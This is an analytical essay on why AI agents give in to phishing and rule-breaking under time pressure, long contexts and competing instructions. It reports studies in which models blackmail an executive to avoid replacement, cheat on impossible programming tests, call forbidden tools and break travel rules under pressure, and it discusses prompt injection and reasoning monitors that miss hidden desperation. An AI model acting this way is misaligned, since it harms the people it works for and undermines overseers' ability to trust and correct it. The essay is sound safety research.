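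*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes this argument about emotions. It reports that strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation made a model cheat more often. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) explains models' responses to persuasion similarly. It adds that human raters reward polite and cooperative answers during later training, which may also teach models to yield to social pressure.

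Human writing also describes careful employees who phone the helpdesk, and it includes a great deal of advice about fraud. Someone could therefore find a human precedent afterwards for whatever the agent does. The explanation is testable only if it specifies in advance which human pattern the agent will copy.

The most obvious explanation is the speed–accuracy trade-off, but models told to hurry seem to write less, as hurried people do, without making more mistakes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a remark such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The remark shortened answers by an average of 5.5% to 10.6%, depending on the set of questions. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets, and on the hardest it rose for five of the six models. However, these were exam questions, and nobody was trying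 to deceive the models, so a deadline might still make an agent more willing to comply with a request.

### Putting the task first

In the goal-conflict explanation, the agent recognises that sending the password is risky. But its instructions and training also favour finishing the bid, and refusing would apparently leave the account locked and make the bid late. The agent gives the bid more weight and sends the password.

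In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that pressure builds when an agent runs out of permitted ways to complete its task. This would explain a run in which the agent writes that a request breaks company policy and then complies, which is hard to explain by a lack of checking. They say this pressure is not a psychological state, nor usually a shortage of reasoning. They report that models with stronger reasoning gave up safety faster because they wrote justifications for breaking the rules.

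However, an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its action. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which a hint changed models' answers but their written reasoning often did not mention the hint. Contradictory instructions could also produce the same behaviour without the agent weighing any risk. The paper suggests a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also has information that another is better. If an agent is as inconsistent about desserts as about passwords, the password result is weak evidence that it knowingly accepted a danger.

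### Urgency as a sign of fraud

The warning-sign explanation concerns urgency in the email's wording, not the user's deadline. Suppose the helpdesk email also demands a reply within ten minutes. Scams often make such demands, and so do the examples in articles that warn about scams. An agent that has learned to associate urgency with scams is more likely to refuse an urgent request than a calm one.

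Tan and colleagues found that urgent phishing emails were more likely to be detected. When they replaced appeals to an existing commitment with authority and urgency, two agents caught every phishing email. But removing the commitment appeals alone had already raised detection from 67% to 92% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4. Only the remaining gains could come from the added authority and urgency, and the test does not separate their effects.

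Even if the explanation is correct, an attacker can easily avoid the protection by writing a calm email. Like people who distrust urgency, the agent may refuse genuine urgent requests.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each explanation predicts the rate of sending the password will change when a researcher varies one factor and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | User's deadline moves from 5 p.m. to noon | Reasoning budget shrinks | Irrelevant text is added |
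|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | No change, unless the agent shortens its reasoning | Rises | Rises |
| Learned response | Rises, even if the reasoning is just as long | No change, unless the context mentions the limit | No change, unless the text describes pressure |
| Goal conflict | Rises if checking with IT would now make the bid late | No change, or falls | No change, unless it obscures the safety rule or the task |
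| Warning sign | No change, but falls if the email itself stresses the deadline | Little change if urgency is easy to recognise | Little change, unless it obscures the email's wording |

If goal conflict explains the failure, a smaller budget could make the agent safer because it leaves less room to build a justification. Goal conflict also gives a more specific prediction about the deadline than learned response does. If the agent had a second account and could submit the bid without replying to the email, the noon deadline should no longer matter under goal conflict, but under learned response it would still make the agent act hurried.

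Changing only one factor at a time requires care. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that a standard way of cutting off reasoning in the model Qwen3 inserts a phrase about limited time. This adds a time cue as well as reducing the reasoning budget, and the researchers compared it with a cut that had no such phrase. Adding irrelevant text causes a similar problem because it also shortens the reasoning, as Rodionov and colleagues found.

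Several explanations may hold at once. A deadline could prompt an agent to write briefly, as a hurried person would, and the shorter reasoning could leave out a check. A learned response would then have caused a resource limit. Effects can also cancel out. Suppose an agent with no deadline fails to recognise 40% of calmly worded phishing emails and complies with exactly those. Urgent wording might reduce the unrecognised share to 20%, while a noon deadline leads the agent to comply with a quarter of the 80% it does recognise. The agent would comply with 20% of the emails because it didn't recognise them and another 20% despite recognising them. The total would still be 40%, so a researcher who recorded only compliance would conclude that pressure had no effect.

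### How an agent's limits differ from a person's

An agent can't be jet-lagged, as Troy Hunt was. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and they normally stay the same between runs. If each email gets a separate run, the model processes the thousandth the same way as the first. Wang and colleagues point out that a model does no computation while it waits for input. Within a long run, earlier text accumulates and may affect later decisions, but an operator can delete it.

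A stated deadline doesn't by itself reduce the computation behind each token either, because the model processes each token through the same layers whether the bid is due at noon or next month. The model also has no direct access to the time and has to estimate it from timestamps or the amount of text. A person with ten minutes left, by contrast, has less time to look at the email.

Real deadlines can also make agents fail by excluding valuable answers, without changing how the agents reason. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory decisions in which software rejected a sample if the model's answer came too late. In one test, they recorded the model's answers and then calculated the effect of a 2.1-second limit. Late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones, and no answer with more than 400 tokens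 of reasoning would have met the limit.

The effect of such a limit on the agent with the password would depend on what the software does when time runs out. If it holds the reply, the password stays safe and the bid may fail. If it switches to a faster mode with no reasoning, the agent may be easier to deceive. Designers choose this fallback, along with the reasoning budget and the standing instructions, whereas an employer can't choose an employee's working memory. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents failed on more than 97% of phishing when researchers gave them instructions optimised to make them fail. It puts human failure in simulated campaigns at roughly 9% to 20%, but those people were not put at a comparable disadvantage.

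Copies of an agent can also share a weakness. If 10% of a company's employees fall for an email, the other 90% may report it. If the company runs a hundred identical agents, an email that deceives one will probably deceive many of the others, although random variation in their output may save some. For the same reason, a thousand runs of one model measure that model precisely but may reveal little about others, so they are not equivalent to a thousand human participants.

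These differences rule out human tiredness as an explanation, but pressure could still make an agent fail in other ways. A deadline can lead a model to generate fewer tokens, even though it doesn't change the amount of computation per token. Models also attend imperfectly to long text, and Rodionov and colleagues cite evidence that long contexts can reduce performance even when a model retrieves the right information. Finally, models learn from human accounts of pressure, so they could reproduce some of its effects without a body that gets tired.

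Millière and Rathkopf call limits on processing during a run "test-time computational bottlenecks". Their example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", and after more it was "glow sticks", which was correct. An agent that sends the password when it has little computation available may likewise be able to recognise the fraud when it has more.

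### The dispute over psychological language

Describing the agent as stressed or panicking may read too much into its behavior. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such language with research in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed apes could learn human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

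The paper warns that AI researchers also rely on striking anecdotes, omit control conditions and overlook simpler explanations. It compares a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. On this view, an agent that writes "I'm running out of time!" may only be playing a hurried assistant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds it useful to attribute beliefs to models, but similarly cautions that those beliefs change easily with context and that models readily treat a described situation as a role to play.

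Others defend psychological terms because such terms help predict behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this predicts its behaviour. Its researchers could often infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run and use it to forecast the second half. Anthropic argues that "desperate" can refer to a measurable pattern inside a model that affects its behaviour, and that avoiding such words could make researchers miss important behaviour. Meincke and colleagues use "parahuman" for human-like responses in systems that lack subjective experience.

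*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that many philosophical theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) in effect replies that the usefulness of a description is not evidence of real beliefs or intentions, which need independent support. Explaining the password failure does not require settling this disagreement, because none of the four explanations' predictions depends on whether the agent has beliefs in the full human sense.

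Refusing all comparison with people is also risky. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism with "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for dismissing a capacity because it doesn't take a recognisably human form. An agent might check an email in a way no person would and still do it reliably.

A psychological word is most useful when researchers state which measurements it stands for and which human features it leaves out. For an agent, "stress" could mean that a deadline raises the rate of unsafe replies while the reasoning budget stays the same. But a stressed employee is usually still stressed when the next email arrives, and the word could lead people to expect the same of an agent. Anthropic found that the emotion-related patterns in its model mostly tracked the text the model was processing or about to write, rather than a lasting mood.

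## Deadlines, computing budgets and stress-like states in agents

The agent with the noon bid could be short of time in three ways. The user may state the deadline. The software running the agent may cap how much reasoning it can write or how many steps it can take. Or the agent may behave as if its context is almost full when it still has plenty of room.

| Pressure | What changes | What stays the same |
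|---|---|---|
| Stated deadline | The text in the context | The reasoning and steps available |
| Real cap | The reasoning or steps available | The text, unless someone tells the agent about the cap |
| Mistaken belief about remaining room | The agent's estimate of what it has left | The room it actually has |

A hurried employee usually faces all of these pressures at once, but researchers can change one for an agent without changing the others. They have studied each kind of pressure in tasks such as planning trips, writing code and answering exam questions, but none of these studies measured phishing susceptibility.

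### Deadlines in PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether pressure leads agents to use a harmful tool that their instructions forbid. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool might, for example, read system logs by seizing access rights the agent should not have. The instructions describe the damage this tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent cannot fix, so only the harmful tool can finish the task.

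The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. One of the six series of messages is about time. In that series, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour, while the predicted loss from a delay grows from under 5% of operations to over 95% and progress checks go from monthly to every second. The senders also rise in rank, from automated notifications to executives and board members. An agent that gives in near the end may therefore be responding to the board member or the predicted losses as much as to the deadline.

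The table shows how often some of the 12 models used the forbidden tool, with all six series combined. The last column shows the results when the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure messages | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
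| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Messages about time raised the use of forbidden tools, but so did the other five series of messages, and the scores were spread over a similar range in each. One of those five suggests that nobody will trace the agent's actions, and another offers the agent more authority. Since such different messages had similar effects, part of the rise may be due to the failing safe tool and the repeated request to finish the task, which are common to all six series.

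The full run also gives an agent many more chances to fail. An agent has up to 12 turns with no pressure messages and up to 156 with all of them. A comparison run with 12 neutral messages, such as "Any progress?", would show how much of the rise comes from pressure and how much from the extra turns.

The timing of the failures suggests that agents often failed without a tight deadline. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 37.1% of scenarios before any pressure message arrived, nearly half of its eventual total. Its failures came at an average pressure level of 1.1 out of 12, so the failures after pressure began must have come at around level 2 on average. In the time-pressure series, the mildest deadline is more than six months away. GPT-4o failed later, at level 5.8 on average.

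Sehwag and colleagues report that for some models, more than 90% of forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. This timing is consistent with a direct response to pressure but doesn't establish one, because an agent that has given up does nothing until the next message arrives. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels, so a neutral message might also have prompted some of its forbidden calls.

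When the researchers asked the models directly whether they could use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the failures. The most common justification for using the tool anyway was that the task required it, and many models also cited the pressure. These results fit the goal-conflict explanation.

The effect of the tool's name may be more relevant to phishing than that of the deadline. Under full pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name sounded dangerous and 59.3% when it sounded harmless. In both cases, the tool did the same thing and the instructions warned against using it. Phishing emails also describe harmful actions in harmless terms, usually without a warning.

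### Breaking rules to meet a deadline

Jiang and Tang put agents in a similar situation. In one of their travel tasks, the user has to be in Tokyo by 09:00, a rule forbids flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the user stressed the urgency, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the wording was not urgent, it refused because no permitted route would arrive in time.

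The study tested five models on 1,000 tasks involving travel, websites, software tools and medical advice, under low and high pressure. Rule adherence is the average share of rule checks that an agent passes at each step, so a score of 0.545 means that the agent passed 54.5% of the checks on average, not that it behaved well in 54.5% of the tasks.

| Model | Rule adherence, low to high pressure | Share of adherence lost | Goal success, low to high pressure |
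|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 24% | 0.131 to 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 28% | 0.122 to 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 8% | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 32% | 0.663 to 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 23% | 0.609 to 0.690 |

Under high pressure, GPT-4o broke more rules and achieved more of its goals. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success. But success rose in only two of the five models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose adherence to the rules fell the most, also succeeded less often. The success score counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success, so a higher score does not show how much an agent gained by breaking rules.

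Jiang and Tang claim that stronger reasoning makes rule-breaking worse. To support this, they had GPT-4o rate each agent's written reasoning from 0 (a principled refusal) to 5 (a full argument that the goal justified breaking the rule). GPT-4o's own reasoning averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B's averaged 1.6. The ratings seem to describe the text well, since they matched the majority view of three human annotators in 92% of a sample of 300.

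However, the ratings poorly predict how much adherence a model loses. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B lost almost the same share of their adherence, and Llama-3-70B, with a rating of 3.5, lost the least. In PropensityBench, a model's general ability correlated only weakly with its use of forbidden tools (about 0.10). A more articulate model may just explain its rule-breaking more fully.

### Reflection and isolation

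Jiang and Tang then tried to restore rule adherence. In the self-reflection condition, the agent had to criticise its own plan for possible violations before carrying it out. In the pressure isolation condition, the model condensed the user's messages and any error logs into a neutral summary in one call, then planned from that summary alone in a second call. A simpler method was to repeat the rules prominently in the instructions. The table shows rule adherence under high pressure.

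| Model | No help | Repeated rules | Self-reflection | Pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.328 | 0.409 | 0.334 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.468 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.558 |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.561 |

Self-reflection lowered GPT-4o's adherence by 0.016. Jiang and Tang take this as evidence that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its excuses, but a change that small could easily be chance, and Qwen3-32B's adherence rose slightly. It is safer to conclude that self-reflection did not help much.

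Pressure isolation raised GPT-4o's adherence by the same small amount, 0.016, which was only about a tenth of what the model had lost under pressure. It recovered 40% of the loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20% for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the rules worked about three times as well for Qwen3-32B, which is evidence against Jiang and Tang's conclusion that changing an agent's architecture is more reliable than changing its instructions.

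A neutral summary did not prevent most of GPT-4o's rule-breaking, which suggests that alarming wording did not cause most of it. The summary may have failed because it could not leave out the deadline. An agent that has to get someone to Tokyo by 09:00 still faces a conflict between the goal and the ban on flying, however calmly the summary describes it. Where isolation did help, the cause is also uncertain, because the summary removed the clutter of failed tool calls along with the pressure.

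### Why rule-breaking differs from being deceived

In every PropensityBench scenario, and in some of Jiang and Tang's tasks, the agent cannot finish its task within the rules. In PropensityBench, this is because the safe tool never works. The right response is to refuse, so these cases test whether the agent will accept failure. They provide little evidence about whether it can spot a deception, because nobody is trying to deceive it and the instructions state the rule.

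The agent with the bid, by contrast, has to work out that the helpdesk email is fake, and it may be able to finish the job safely by checking with the real helpdesk. An agent could refuse every forbidden tool in PropensityBench and still send the password because it never realised that a rule applied, while another might recognise every phishing email but book the forbidden flight to Tokyo.

The two studies are therefore most informative about cases in which an agent recognises a phishing email as risky but complies anyway. Even in those cases, they probably overstate the effect of a deadline on ordinary work, which an agent can usually finish safely. Neither study reports what happens when the deadline is tight and the safe tool works.

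### More reasoning and resistance to manipulation

A real cap on reasoning tests the resource-limit explanation more directly, because it changes how much checking an agent can do. Most of the evidence comes from letting models reason more, and most of it suggests that this makes them harder to manipulate. Zaremba and colleagues found this benefit in two OpenAI models without special training against attacks or adjustment for the kind of attack. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero.

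The benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend on what the model has to work out. Wu and Xiang gave open models larger reasoning budgets in three tests. Resistance generally improved against prompt injection and attempts to extract secret instructions, but barely changed for openly harmful requests. A model facing a prompt injection has to decide which text to obey, and more reasoning can help it keep to the right instructions. An openly harmful request takes less working out, so extra reasoning helps less. A well-written phishing email is closer to a prompt injection in this respect.

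When an attacker can see the reasoning, length alone could reverse the benefit, as in Wu and Xiang's results. If every 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 1% chance of mentioning a password, 10,000 tokens have nearly a 10% chance. This would matter for an email agent if its reasoning ended up in a reply or in a log that outsiders could read.

Persuasion is closer to phishing than prompt injection is, because it works through the content of a message. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compares the same models with and without reasoning before they answer. The models were markedly harder to persuade when they reasoned first. But a model that never changes its answer would also be hard to persuade, just as a person who flags every email would catch all the phishing. To show that reasoning improves judgement, a study also has to measure whether the models accept good arguments.

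*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tests how 23 models respond to group pressure when answering multiple-choice exam questions. It measures both resistance to a group that is wrong and receptivity to a group that is right. Most ways of making a model more resistant also made it less receptive, which resembles a shift in response bias. The exception was having the model reason before answering.

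| Subjects | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer can be worked out | +7.2 points | +9.6 points |
| Answer has to be recalled | +0.9 points | −1.3 points |

Reasoning improved both measures when the model could work out the answer independently of the group, but had no reliable effect on either when the answer depended on recall. Phishing emails contain both kinds of problem. An agent can work out that a link leads somewhere other than the sender's company, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether an engineer really needs an API token today. It has to look that up or ask someone. Antonucci and colleagues' timers had a similar limit, because they made people wait without giving them anything to check.

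At least one study found no benefit from more reasoning. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compares high and medium reasoning effort across ten topics, using prompts framed to steer the model's answer. The models gave the answer they were steered toward almost equally often at both settings, and the framing mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. But medium effort already involves a fair amount of reasoning, and most of the gain may come from the first few hundred tokens. In that case, a moderate cap on reasoning would do little harm, but a severe one could do a lot.

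Stopping a model partway through its reasoning may also have a different effect from letting it plan a short answer. For example, a sudden limit would prevent an agent from looking up the sender's address if it had left that check until last, but not if it had done it early.

### Stopping early near a context limit

In September 2025, Cognition was adapting its coding agent Devin to Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reports that the company saw the model take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of context, even with ample room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety".

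Cognition's fix is better evidence of what caused the shortcuts than the shortcuts themselves are. The company turned on a mode that allows a million tokens of context but capped the model's use at 200,000, and it reports that the shortcuts disappeared. The model had no more usable context than before, so the change probably came from its estimate of how much it had. This is one company's observation of its own product, with no published rates, and the million-token mode might differ from the normal one in other ways.

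The estimates may come from a feature of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic built to track how many tokens it has available during a conversation. A model that receives or produces a running count can respond to it, much as a student in an exam can respond to the clock.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour while building agents that write whole applications over several hours. Its engineers first tried compaction, which frees up space by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to finish too soon. A complete reset, in which a new agent started with an empty context and handover notes, worked. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early without resets, so the engineers dropped them.

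Premature finishing is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Models may have learned it from human writing, since people who run out of time also wrap up quickly. A training penalty for reaching the limit before giving an answer could also be enough to teach a model to finish early. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 fits either explanation.

In a related test, PropensityBench sends the agent a series of messages saying that it has less than 1% of its processing power left or can make only one more tool call. The agent still gets up to 12 turns after each message, so the shortage exists only in the text. These messages also made agents use the forbidden tool more often, but the scenarios were the same ones, in which the safe tool was broken.

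Finishing early could make an agent that reads email either more or less susceptible to phishing. An agent rushing to finish might answer the helpdesk without checking the address, or it might leave the email unanswered, which would keep the password safe.

### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

In its study of emotion concepts, which also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked inside the model for something that might link pressure to behaviour. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for the pattern of activations that corresponded to each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate".

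They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, covering 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. Then they fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and averaged them. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = average activation for stories about e − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. They measured how strongly an emotion was present at any point by comparing the model's activations there with that emotion's vector.

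The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, increasing only the stated dose from a safe to a dangerous level made the "afraid" vector rise and the "calm" vector fall. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

### When the "desperate" vector rises

Anthropic reports that this vector became more active in several situations. In a long coding session, it rose when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, it rose after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. In a test where the model played an email assistant about to be replaced, it spiked as the model wrote that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided to blackmail an executive.

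In Anthropic's example of a low budget, the model reasoned that it needed to be efficient and should continue with the remaining tasks, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. That was a sensible response. The same vector can therefore accompany both careful work and cheating, so a high reading doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is about to do something unsafe.

The vector also activates when the model reads about someone else's desperation. In the blackmail test, it was active while the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about an affair. A phishing email from a panicking "colleague" would probably activate it too, whether or not the panic affected the agent's answer. The emotions active while the model reads a message can differ from those active when it replies. Across eight test messages, the correlation between emotions active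 at the end of the user's message and those active just before the model's reply was only 0.11.

### What steering changed

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour or merely accompany it by steering the model, that is, adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Steering had the same effects on cheating in the impossible programming tasks. Anthropic notes that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

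This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the task and its wording stayed the same. But steering is artificial and may push a vector further than any deadline would. The blackmail and programming experiments also did not vary the token budget. They show that the "desperate" vector can increase misbehaviour, and the coding session shows that a low budget can activate the vector, but together these findings do not establish that a low budget causes misbehaviour.

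Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as if the model were less hesitant, so more agitation was not always worse. If susceptibility to phishing works similarly, a slightly "nervous" agent might be safer than a perfectly calm one.

Desperation may not show in what the model writes. Reducing the "calm" vector made the model cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Someone who checked an agent's reasoning for signs of panic could therefore miss the problem. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors themselves, although in an email agent such a monitor might also go off whenever a sender sounded desperate.

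*Gemotions*, an attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment in an open model, found much smaller effects. Google's Gemma4-31B blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% when steered toward desperation and 82% when steered toward calm. The direction matches Anthropic's result, but the high starting rate left little room for an increase, and a three-point difference is weak evidence without a very large number of runs.

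### Why it differs from lasting stress

Anthropic's emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors represent the character's fear and may return to representing Claude's own reactions when the story ends. The researchers found no activity that acted as a lasting emotional state.

A person can stay stressed after the cause is gone, but a similar lasting effect in a model would have to come from the text in its context. An alarming message can affect later answers while it remains there.

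In one of Anthropic's tests, emotional context affected how a model processed text shortly after it. A user described a marriage as either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then mentioned an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's later layers differed between the two versions even on the identical sentence, and the "happy" vector was higher before the reply in the good version. An agent might likewise process a neutral email differently after a frantic one.

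*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotion reorganises attention, changes how quickly people decide and alters their motivation, whereas the evidence from Claude shows changes in output without these broader effects. The paper also notes that the brain patterns associated with human emotions vary, unlike the consistent vectors that Anthropic found.

Attention matters most for phishing. Stress could make a person more susceptible by drawing attention away from the sender's address or by shortening the time spent on an email. Anthropic's steering experiments on blackmail and cheating measured what the model would do, not how well it could tell true from false. A "desperate" agent might be more likely to send the password even if it recognised the fake helpdesk just as well.

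## Long contexts and competing instructions in agents

By the time the fake helpdesk email arrives, the agent with the noon bid may have read dozens of forms, web pages and messages. The company's rule against sending passwords by email may be tens of thousands of tokens back, near the start of the context. The rule can stop the agent only if it influences what the agent writes next, and everything else in the context also affects that output. A crowded context is the most obvious counterpart of cognitive load, but text can interfere for several reasons, and recent models handle some of them much better than others.

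### How a model draws on its context

Before a model writes a token, it scores every earlier token in the context for relevance to its current position. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. Researchers call this process attention. Every layer runs it many times in parallel, and each run may pick out something different.

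Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the formula for the share. If the password rule has the score s\* and every other token j has the score s_j, the rule's share is

a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j))

The table treats the rule as a single token with a score of 10.

| Other text in the context | Rule's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens, each scoring 0 | 96% |
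| 100,000 unrelated tokens, each scoring 0 | 18% |
| 100,000 unrelated tokens, each scoring −5 | 97% |
| Two similar rules, each scoring 10 | 33% |

A long text does little harm if the model scores it low enough, while two similar lines can take most of the attention. The attention formula alone doesn't show which happens in practice, because that depends on the scores the model has learned to give. A model with a context limit of a million tokens can receive that much text, but a rule well within the limit can still get too little attention to affect the answer.

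*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an estimate that people can hold about four meaningful items in working memory at once, and these fade without attention. Text in a model's context doesn't fade, so the model's difficulty is selecting the right part rather than retaining it.

### Irrelevant text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without the extra text. A model can therefore find information and still fail to use it. Even blank space lowered some models' scores. With 30,000 blank tokens, Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on questions of this kind, while GPT-4o lost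 only 1. All of these models are now well out of date.

Liu found almost no such drop in accuracy when small models only had to look something up. A model read a line such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and later had to give the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence around the line. But about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%. Irrelevant text seems to harm reasoning more than lookup, which fits Rodionov and colleagues' finding that such text makes models cut their reasoning short.

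Newer models can take far more text before their recall declines. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three other models on an invented encyclopedia of solar systems, guilds and creatures. All five recalled at least 98% of the facts with up to 64,000 tokens of it in the context. With about 512,000 tokens, Gemini recalled 93% to 100% and Sonnet 67% to 87%, depending on how the text was formatted. The added text consisted of similar entries, so the decline may come from confusion between them as well as from length.

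Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements, such as a wrong diameter for a star. They rarely agreed at any context length, but Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 79% of the time with 512,000. An agent that responded to the helpdesk email by declining to act would keep the password safe, but it might also fail to submit the bid.

### Many instructions at once

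Companies tend to add rules to an agent's standing instructions over time. In another experiment, Eliav asked the same five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 92%, 31% and 2%.

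Some decline is inevitable, because more rules mean more chances to break one. But if Sonnet had followed each of the 80 rules as reliably as it did when there were 10 (about 99.4% of the time), it would still have written a perfect essay 60% of the time. Either the model became less reliable on each rule or the task became harder. The second is plausible, since fitting dozens of required words into a short essay would be difficult for anyone.

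Kutomanov avoided this problem by using rules that don't interact. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older model, could handle about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. Both numbers are far above four, but the comparison with people is loose because the model had the list of rules available throughout.

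A perfect-essay rate of zero is also weak evidence about how often a model follows any single rule, because an essay that breaks one of 80 rules counts the same as one that breaks them all. Kutomanov cites a 2025 benchmark, IFScale, in which the best of 20 models still included 68% of 500 required words. An agent with a long list of rules would probably follow the password rule most of the time, but an attacker can send many emails and needs only one success.

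### Interference between similar items

Similar items reduce accuracy much more than neutral text does. When Liu surrounded the river's code with other lines in the same format, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from lines that gave a different code for the same word. In shorter contexts, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when there was no such line and 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one.

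The attention share predicted these failures far better than length did. It explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the probability the models gave the correct code, while length explained 2% to 8%. But Liu measured attention without changing it, so this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors. Some of the errors were also unavoidable, because nothing in the text showed which of two codes for the river was correct, and even a perfect reader would have had to guess.

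*Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a fairer test, in which a model reads a stream of updates and then has to give the latest value for each item. According to Kutomanov's summary, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with 2 items but right less than 5% of the time with 46, even though the text was the same length. Outdated values also interfere with people's recall, but their recall usually stops getting worse after a certain point. *Unable to Forget* attributes this to people's ability to discard outdated associations. Prompt instructions helped the models only slightly.

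In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier items disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. People usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

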